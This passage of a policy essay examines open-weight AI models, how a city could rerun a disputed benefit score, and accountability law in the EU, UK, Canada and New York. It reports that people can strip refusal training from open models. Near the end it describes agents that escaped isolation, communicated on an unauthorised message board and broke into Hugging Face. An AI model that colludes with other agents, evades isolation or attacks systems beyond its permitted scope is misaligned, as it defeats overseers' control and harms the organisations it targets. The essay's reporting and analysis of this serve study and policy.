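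The developer can take the file off its website and ask hosting sites to do the same, which slows new downloads but leaves existing copies in use. The most detailed guidance on the problem is Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.AI, the developer of the open-weight GLM models. According to the framework, hosting sites and deployers are the main parties who can still check users' identities or monitor use after release. A licence can forbid certain uses, but its terms may disappear when someone uploads a modified version. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open models despite a licence prohibiting it.

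A developer can fix a closed model for every user, but can only publish a corrected version of an open model and hope that people install it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that by August 2025 people had shared over 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. A flaw in the original can persist in many of these versions, leaving unrelated products with the same flaw.

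The table shows who can act at each layer once a model is in use.

| Layer | Closed model, used through the developer's service | Open-weight model, on the deployer's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Data and training | Developer can retrain and replace the model for everyone | Developer can publish a new version; deployer decides whether to install it and checks its own further training |
| Release | Developer can withdraw the model | Nobody can recall the copies |
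| Deployment | Developer can filter requests and close accounts | Deployer chooses the filters and can remove them |
| Individual decisions | Deployer's reviewers | Deployer's reviewers |
| Monitoring | Developer can look for patterns across customers; deployer sees its own cases | Each deployer sees only its own cases |
| Appeal | Deployer, which may need the supplier's help to explain a score | Deployer, which can rerun the model itself |

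The city's caseworkers and appeals officers have the same jobs whether the city uses an open model or a supplier's. The biggest change is in monitoring. Suppose 50 cities use the same model, each for 20,000 applications a year, and a fault affects one application in 20,000. Each city would see about one case a year and probably dismiss it as a fluke. A supplier that served all 50 might notice the pattern if the cities reported their cases to it. Cities with an open model would have to set up their own way of sharing reports.

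The city at least wants its model to work properly. A fraudster who runs a copy at home has no reason to keep logs, and no caseworker will read the outputs before they reach a victim.

### Safeguards that survive modification

Developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests. For a closed model they can add filters and ban users who try to get around them. Anyone who runs an open model can switch the filters off, and AISI reports that people with the weights can often easily reverse the refusal training as well. The American company Thinking Machines assumed people could do this to Inkling, the open-weight model it released. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company therefore also tested versions without refusals, to see what the model could do for someone who had removed them.

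Refusals can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on harmless data damaged a model's safety training. So if the city's model also answers applicants' questions, the city should repeat the developer's safety tests after each round of further training. Fairness repairs have the same weakness. An employer can leave out the change that hides race and gender in a hiring model's activations, or accidentally undo it when updating the software.

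Some researchers have tried to make trained models forget dangerous knowledge. According to Tse and colleagues, these methods have tended to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and tests sometimes made the protection look more durable than it was.

Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data has worked better. Models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining much more strongly than models that developers had patched afterwards, and did equally well on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give such a model the missing information, for example in a document. Thinking Machines also cautions that a capable model might work out the missing facts by reasoning. Its argument for filtering relies mainly on biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge comes from specific experiments. Filtering seems less promising against hacking, which uses many of the same skills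 as ordinary programming.

### The deployer as overseer

Holding the weights has advantages for a deployer that takes oversight seriously. The supplier of a closed model may change or retire it, while an open model provides a base that, in AISI's words, "providers can't change or deprecate". The city can test one version, use it all year and decide for itself when to replace it. But it also has to find and install corrections itself.

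The city can also log every step when it runs the model on its own computers. With a closed model, it can record what it sends and receives, but it may not see the instructions or filters that the supplier adds in between.

Holding the weights also makes the city less dependent on a supplier. Three providers account for roughly 88% of American companies' use of AI through online interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, a company that develops open models, but the concern about dependence is reasonable. If the price rises, a city that rents its model has to accept the increase or quickly find a replacement.

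Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese open-weight models uncritically only exchange one dependency for another. This is slightly overstated, because nobody can take away a model that a city has already downloaded. But the city would still depend on the developer for the next version, and on its own staff and computers to run the current one. The largest open models need far more computing power than most cities own. If the city rents computers from a hosting company, it also has to trust that company to run the right model.

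### Rerunning a disputed decision

Fixed weights could be particularly useful in an appeal. Suppose the city's model scores applications from 0 to 1 and flags those above 0.80. In March an applicant scores 0.84, and an investigation delays her payment. She appeals in June. She has discovered that the city entered one of her payslips twice, and she explains that a hospital stay caused a gap in her income.

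By June the city has retrained the model, and the new version gives her 0.71. This tells the appeals officer little about March, because the retraining could have lowered her score even if her file had been correct. The officer needs the March version. With it, a technician can change one thing at a time (all the scores are invented):

| File given to the March version | Score | What the officer learns |
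|---|---|---|
| Exactly as it was in March | 0.84 | The city has the right model and records |
| Without the duplicate payslip | 0.77 | The city's mistake put her over the cut-off |
| Without the duplicate, and with an address in another district | 0.69 | Her district also raised her score |

The second run shows that the flag was a mistake. The third run should go to the analysts, because it may affect everyone in her district. If the model has no input for the hospital stay, no rerun can account for it, so the officer has to weigh that evidence in person.

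To repeat the March score, the city needs more than the weights it downloaded. It must keep:

- its own version of the weights, after further training
- the input exactly as the model received it, including errors and blank fields
- the program that turned the application form into that input
- the cut-off and other settings, any written instructions to the model, and the starting number if the model makes random choices
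- the versions of the software and the type of processor.

Peng and Nair traced several of the power-grid model's failures to the code that prepares input, which is easy to forget. Even Amsterdam, which controlled its own welfare model, could not exactly reproduce all of its earlier results.

The city should also store a digital fingerprint of the weights with each decision. This is a short code calculated from the weights file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The city could still rewrite its own logs afterwards. To guard against that, it could send a fingerprint of each day's log to a court or an ombudsman.

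A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, so keeping a new version every three months for six years would need 384 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Keeping personal files that long is harder to justify, because data protection law limits how long the city may hold them. The city could delete most of these files once the time for appeals has passed.

Even with all these records, rounding may change the last digits of a score. This matters only near the cut-off, where 0.8001 could become 0.7999. A model that makes random choices is a bigger problem if nobody recorded the starting number. In that case, the technician could run the file 100 times. If the model flagged the applicant in 55 of those runs, the officer would know that the original flag had been only about as likely as not.

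If rerunning the model produces the same score, the records are right, but the score may still be unfair. Nobody can check the caseworker's decision by rerunning it, so the city also has to record what the caseworker saw and why they approved the investigation.

Reruns can also help people who never appeal. If faulty software entered the payslip twice, the city can correct the other affected files and run them through the March version again. It can then contact everyone whose score falls below the cut-off.

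A closed supplier could promise in its contract to keep each version for six years and rerun files on request, but the city and the applicant would have to trust it to use the right version. With open weights, the applicant's own expert could repeat the test if the city shared its version and the applicant's file.

### How far open models are behind

The dispute over open release is mainly about models much more capable than a benefits office needs. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, matched each leading open model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a similar comparison for cybersecurity by the research group Epoch AI.

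| Ability and date | Open-weight model | Time behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | About 3 months |
| General, December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | About 6 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |

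AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity through most of 2025, so it concluded that the gap was narrowing. Epoch AI's longer gap in October doesn't necessarily contradict this. AISI compared release dates, whereas Epoch AI counted back from October, and a gap measured that way grows until a better open model appears. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The groups also used different tests, and some of Epoch AI's scores are based on only a few tests.

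General scores can hide a larger gap in a dangerous skill. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release by Raschka's measure, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did far worse than leading American models in British and American government tests of offensive hacking. It still did better than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. CAISI, the American testing centre, had found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison, but was potentially more resistant to hijacking than other Chinese open models.

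### The dispute over capable open models

An AI Frontiers essay argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict them only if the risk is unacceptable and nothing less burdensome would reduce it. The essay accepts that people can modify open models and that developers may be unable to withdraw them. But banks can block suspicious payments and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons, so safety doesn't depend on the model alone. If open models always lag behind closed ones, the essay warns, everyone else will have to rent essential technology from a few companies and will be unable to inspect or adapt it.

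Others emphasise political power. Giandana Gigena's *Openness in AI development* (2026), written for the digital rights group Access Now, describes initiatives that show how openness can give people more agency over AI. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the Journal of Democracy, argues that activists need open models to fight authoritarian governments.

Critics reply that a developer can't take back a capable model it released too early, though it can still release one it has held back. Özcan and colleagues add that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could itself be harmful. Delay also has drawbacks, because researchers and defenders go without the model in the meantime.

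The essay's strongest factual claim, made in August 2025, was that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That now looks wrong, at least for hacking. In April 2026, according to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever observed. Both models are closed, but GLM-5.3, which is open, scores only slightly below them on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

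It is harder to say whether attackers or defenders gain more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the defences that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated. He points out that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face has skilled engineers who could use an open model during an attack, so its experience is a poor guide to what a hospital or a small city could do.

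Supporters often want developers to judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do. This is sensible, since withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is available. But the result depends on which model the developer uses for comparison. An open model that matches a closed one still adds some risk, because the closed model's developer can watch for misuse and ban users. If developers compare each new model only with the last open one, the risk can also grow in small steps. Ten releases that each add 10% would raise it to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the original level, although each would look acceptable on its own. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well.

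### Between open and closed

Several proposals are meant to keep most of the benefits of openness while delaying the publication of the weights, which can't be undone. In a staged release, the developer first gives a few trusted groups access, then sells monitored access to the public, and publishes the weights last. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, which vetted security partners tested first. Other users got access later, and Z.AI published the weights only after the safety evaluations. Thinking Machines suggests an extra stage in which customers can train the model further on the developer's computers, where the developer can still monitor them and revoke access.

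The main advantage of the stages is that a developer can stop at any of them, without publishing the model, if it finds a serious problem. But Thinking Machines admits that it has not settled what evidence a developer should need before moving a model to the next stage. The developer making that decision also has an incentive to release the model, because a release brings it customers and publicity.

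Testing before release has support on both sides. AI Frontiers would accept a rule that developers of the most capable models get outside evaluations and share the results with government institutes. The tests have to cover changes other people might make to the model. Thinking Machines had four outside organisations test Inkling, and also trained versions of it to comply with harmful requests. Those versions were no more capable in biology, chemistry or hacking than other open models, so the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk. Comparing only with existing open models carries the risk of small steps described above.

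A third proposal would keep open models some distance behind closed ones, to give defenders time to find and repair weaknesses. OpenAI approved its open gpt-oss model partly because it was less capable than the company's best closed models, according to AI Frontiers. A general rule would have to specify the distance and the test used to measure it. By Raschka's measure, a six-month rule would have delayed Amazon Ergo by about a week and Kimi K3.1 Pro by about four months. A rule based on hacking tests would give different dates. Unless the rule applied everywhere, one company could publish a model as capable as the one another was holding back.

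Tse and colleagues combine these ideas in three zones. Developers should fully release models in the green zone, where the risk is broadly acceptable even after harmful modification. They should release yellow-zone models in stages or restrict access to them, and suspend the release of red-zone models. Because safeguards don't last, an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. The zones depend on an overall judgement and have no numerical limits, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe?* suggests that some weights might in future be available only to verified users for approved purposes. Developers would have to choose those users carefully, since one leaked copy could make the model impossible to recall.

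So far governments have mostly left these decisions to developers. In the summer of 2026 US policymakers debated a ban on open models and decided against it, according to Mozilla. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models does not appear to cover open ones.

The city could use an open model from well behind the frontier, since ranking benefit applications doesn't require skill in hacking or biology. For releases like that, Tse and colleagues recommend only light measures, such as simplified evaluation and industry self-governance. Those measures would not reveal whether the model treats two districts differently, so the city would still have to test that itself.

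## Who is accountable when the checks fail?

Rerunning the March version of the city's model can show that a duplicate payslip delayed an applicant's housing benefit, but not who owes her an explanation or who should pay the late fee her landlord charged. She needs someone who is required to answer for the decision, and neither publishing the model nor having a caseworker sign off is enough to ensure that.

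Even if a city publishes the model that scored a benefits claimant, so that her expert can see how it produced the score, and a caseworker signs off on the investigation, everyone involved might still refer her to someone else if the investigation was a mistake. The developer gave the weights away under a licence that disclaims liability, as open-source licences generally do. The consultant who trained the model on old files followed the city's instructions. The caseworker followed the guidance, and the head of benefits points out that the caseworker approved the file. A city with a secret model and no caseworkers could treat her better if its rules required the head of benefits to explain each mistake and pay compensation for it within a month.

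In that second city, though, she would find the mistake much harder to prove. Jankov and Piernot (2026) point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to reconstruct it. Company systems tend to log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version or cut-off that produced a particular result. Openness and good records therefore help with accountability, but they can't replace it.

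### The nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) described how the person nearest the controls of a highly automated system can be blamed for an outcome they had little control over. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Clogged filters had caused trouble for weeks, but the managers had kept the reactor running. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline.

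When Elish wrote, the safety driver in the fatal Uber crash in Arizona did not yet know whether she would be charged. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Investigators had faulted both the driver and Uber, but she was the only party a criminal court punished.

Elish's evidence comes from a few famous accidents, which can't show how often this happens. Leaders are sometimes held accountable. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 over the childcare-benefits scandal, though only after years of complaints from parents and a parliamentary inquiry. The city's caseworkers are still in a weak position. If they have seven minutes per file, they will approve some wrong scores, and the log that proves a person reviewed each file also identifies which caseworker to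 discipline.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argued that laws can make this problem worse. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world, mostly passed or proposed laws. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by adding a person. Fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion. Seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", but none of them defined the word.

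Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies require of them. His second, which follows from the first, is that lawmakers who believe a reviewer will catch the errors will accept a system they would otherwise have rejected. When that system fails, its buyers and sellers can blame the reviewer. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, all three companies behind the system blamed the way the police had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time.

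He also criticises a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have given the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences. This doesn't quite answer the court, which could allow scores to influence some sentences and still find that the score did not influence this one. His stronger argument is that if the court doubted the score's accuracy, a judge's discretion was a poor remedy.

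His remedy has two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. It would then publish the justification, which the public would have to review and approve before the agency could use the system. Amsterdam did much of the first stage with Smart Check but skipped the second.

Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, discusses two other works alongside Green's. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof and colleagues argue that correcting errors is only one of several purposes people serve in automated systems. A caseworker who can't spot a bad score may still slow the process down, or be the person an applicant can reach by phone. Laux (2024) emphasises the institution around the reviewer, including its incentives and competence. Neither work justifies an agency's use of a reviewer who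 is there only to sign. Like Green's remedy, Laux's argument makes the organisation responsible for whether review works.

Later evidence is more favorable to human reviewers than Green's assessment was. In Dane County, commissioners made better bail decisions than they would have by always following the score, and child-welfare staff in Allegheny County narrowed the racial gap that the tool alone would have produced. These findings support Green's demand for local evidence more than his claim that people generally fail. His remedy is also incomplete because an agency would have to justify its algorithm but not the caseworkers it already employs, and Amsterdam's caseworkers turned out to be biased too.

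### European law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

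An organisation can try to avoid Article 22 by having someone approve each output, but European regulators have said that a token gesture does not count. It can also argue that someone else made the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, did this after it gave a woman a low score and a German bank refused her a loan. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

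If the court had not counted SCHUFA's score as the decision, the loan applicant would have had nobody to hold to account. The bank had decided on her loan but didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, had no duty to tell her. By the same reasoning, the city's score could count as the decision if caseworkers nearly always follow it, even though they sign every file. The court did not say how heavily people must rely on a score before it counts as the decision, and the override rate alone would not settle that.

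In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had actually used their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. So even if the city published every weight in its model, it could still owe the applicant an explanation.

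### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets more detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those used to decide who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

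The Act names a psychological bias, which is unusual for a law, but being aware of the bias is a weak defence against it. The hiring and banking professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, despite a clear warning about it. Other parts of the Act may help more, such as the rule that deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

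In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says how to meet the duty of human oversight, how to enforce it or who the overseer should be. The complaint about enforcement is overstated, since companies that break the oversight rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each EU country decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so a city might face no fine.

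The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act also gives open-source developers some exemptions:

| What the developer publishes | What the developer need not do | When the exemption ends |
|---|---|---|
| A complete AI system | Follow most of the Act | Someone offers or uses it as a high-risk system, for a banned practice, or where people must be told about the AI |
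| A general-purpose model | Write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model | The developer charges for it, restricts its use in the licence, or the model poses a "systemic risk" |
| Another tool or component | Sign an agreement to help whoever builds it into a high-risk system | The developer charges for it |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that covers the most powerful models. Even an exempt developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

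These exemptions make sense for volunteers, who could not afford lawyers, but they leave the city with more to do. If the city buys a finished benefit-scoring system, the supplier must test and document it. If it builds its own on an open model, it can inspect and change the model, but it takes on the supplier's duties as well as the deployer's, and with them most of the legal responsibility. The model's developer may not have to give the city any documentation.

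*Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) notes that the Act leaves other laws to decide who pays compensation, although its division of duties will influence how courts assign blame. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers pay for injuries and property damage from defective software. It exempts open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is still liable. The housing-benefit applicant could not use this law, because her loss is purely financial.

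### Meaningful involvement in UK law

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. In a 2017 House of Lords debate, a speaker had opposed adding this test to the data protection bill, saying that the existing wording already excluded token involvement. According to Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection Bill [HL]* (2017), the speaker added that a person's involvement "has to address the basis for the decision".

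The same Act allows many more automated decisions. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* explains that organisations may make them as long as people can object, ask for human intervention and challenge the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which many benefit files contain. Ministers can decide by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement. Computer Weekly fears this power could let them waive restrictions where a human reviewer is impractical. Clement-Jones (2025), a Liberal Democrat peer, had objected that the bill did not clearly define meaningful involvement, and that a mostly automated decision can lack meaningful oversight even if a person takes part.

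Human review therefore has two roles in UK law, as Shoosmiths' *Humans in the Lead* (2026) explains. It helps determine which rules apply to a decision, and those rules also require it. The first role gives the city a reason to make its caseworkers' involvement sound as substantial as it can.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed this problem in September 2026. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's summary, states that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. According to Crick, the committee wants the reviewer to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view. He adds that the reviewer needs enough time, and permission to act on that view.

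In its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee calls the law "patchy and confused". It objects that powerful developers can pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to prevent harm, and it wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best placed to prevent it. That would be the developer for a backdoor in the weights, but the city for its lopsided fraud records, because the developer never saw them.

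The committee called for an AI Bill and a single independent regulator. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI and none is dedicated to it. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's 20 recommendations include prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights and a duty of due diligence for everyone in the supply chain.

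The government's response was due by 14 November but had not appeared by 1 December, when Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) urged the prime minister to act. Meanwhile, a Commons committee had published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British AI regulation, including liability and redress, and safeguards for irreversible releases.

### Canada's directive

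Canada has come closest to making the whole proposal a rule. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which federal departments have had to follow since 2020, combines published code, outside review and human decisions. Before a department uses a system to make or support a decision about someone, it must fill in a questionnaire about the system's likely effects and publish the result. The score puts the system at one of four levels.

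| Impact level | Outside review | Who makes the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or none | None | The system may | Nobody further |
| II: moderate | At least one expert | The system may | Nobody further |
| III: high | At least one expert | A person | The department's most senior official |
| IV: very high | Two experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

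Departments must also tell people about the automation, explain decisions and tell them how to appeal. They must release custom code that the government owns, with exceptions for reasons such as security. If a system is proprietary, the department must keep the right to test it and to let outsiders review it. The directive makes a senior official in charge of the programme responsible for meeting these requirements, so applicants have a specific official to complain to.

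The city's model might need less human review under these rules than one would expect. The levels depend partly on how long an effect lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. A six-week delay could count as short and reversible, which would put the model at Level II and allow it to open investigations without a caseworker. The department also answers the questionnaire itself. The duty to publish covers source code but does not clearly cover the weights or the training data, where most of a model's faults are.

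The evidence on compliance is discouraging. By the spring of 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University had found about 300 automated tools in the Canadian federal government, but departments had published only about 20 impact assessments. Many of the tools were chatbots or research projects that didn't need one, so the gap overstates the number of violations. Departments can also avoid the rules by how they classify a tool. The immigration department did no assessment for Chinook, a program that displays visa applications for officers to process in bulk, because it said Chinook does not make or recommend decisions. In November 2025 the government published its own register, which lists more than 400 AI systems.

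The directive is an instruction to departments, enforced mainly by other officials. An applicant can challenge an unfair decision in court, but the directive itself does not entitle them to compensation.

### Do disclosure duties work?

New York City's hiring law relies on disclosure more than any of these. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The summary compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. Employers do not have to pass the audit. The city assumed that publicity, or fear of discrimination suits, would push them to address any bias it found.

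For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for the disclosures required by New York City's law on automated hiring tools. They found audit summaries for 18 employers and notices to candidates for 13. The missing summaries don't prove that the other employers broke the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Under the city's rules, a tool qualifies only if employers rely on it alone, give it more weight than any other factor or let it overrule a person's conclusion. An employer can therefore publish nothing if it decides, or merely claims, that its recruiters have the final say.

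In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforces the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city had received two complaints in two years, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city helpline never reached the right department. Few complaints are to be expected, since rejected candidates who never got a notice would not know they had anything to complain about.

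Public algorithm registers have a similar problem. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI, and they reported 433 systems, some of them experiments. Only 5% were in the national register, which was still voluntary. Britain made its register compulsory for central departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 entries in January 2025. Entries can also be inaccurate, as Amsterdam's outdated entry for Smart Check shows.

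Disclosure can still be useful despite these failures. Lighthouse Reports and other investigators have made good use of published material, and with a register they at least know what to ask for. But New York, Canada and the Netherlands all largely let organisations decide whether they had anything to disclose, and nobody checked most of the answers. Giving an inspector the power to demand records from a random sample of employers would probably reveal more than issuing another template for the summary.

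### An investigation on the company's terms

With a closed system, the company also controls what investigators can see. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, roughly 700 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). They planned the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

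METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers events from 26 June to 13 July. The three investigators, one of them a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had six days and an agreed list of questions, and OpenAI could redact their report. They produced the best outside account of the attack. Published weights could not have replaced it, because they hold no record of what the agents wrote to one another. But the investigators studied how the agents behaved, and a different kind of inquiry would be needed to establish who at OpenAI approved the test environment and who should have noticed the message board.

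No law required even this much. California requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that arise outside an evaluation. The break-in did not meet that definition. By contrast, the American agency that investigated the Uber crash had the legal power to demand records, chose its own questions and published findings that embarrassed the company.

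### Responsibility at the top

Financial regulators have long dealt with firms whose systems no single employee understands. In May 2026, executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across countries, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than putting a human in the loop, as Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*.

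British banking rules already fit this view. Each important area of a bank's business must have a named senior manager, and regulators can fine that person if something goes wrong that they didn't take reasonable steps to prevent. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million and later fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to supervise the system's supplier properly. The failure did not involve AI, but the arrangement was similar to the city's, because TSB relied on a system that a supplier had built.

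A senior manager can also become a scapegoat but, unlike a caseworker, can address the causes. The city's head of benefits can hire more reviewers, raise the cut-off score or stop using the model. If the head of benefits had to show that they had taken reasonable steps, the obvious evidence would be the caseworkers' detection rate, the results of random checks and a record of what changed after each fault. An approval log with 20,000 signatures would show only that people had signed. But the rule for banks does not cover city officials, so the city would have to write the duty into the job and decide who enforces it. The applicant would still need a separate right to compensation, because a fine on the head of benefits would not go to her.
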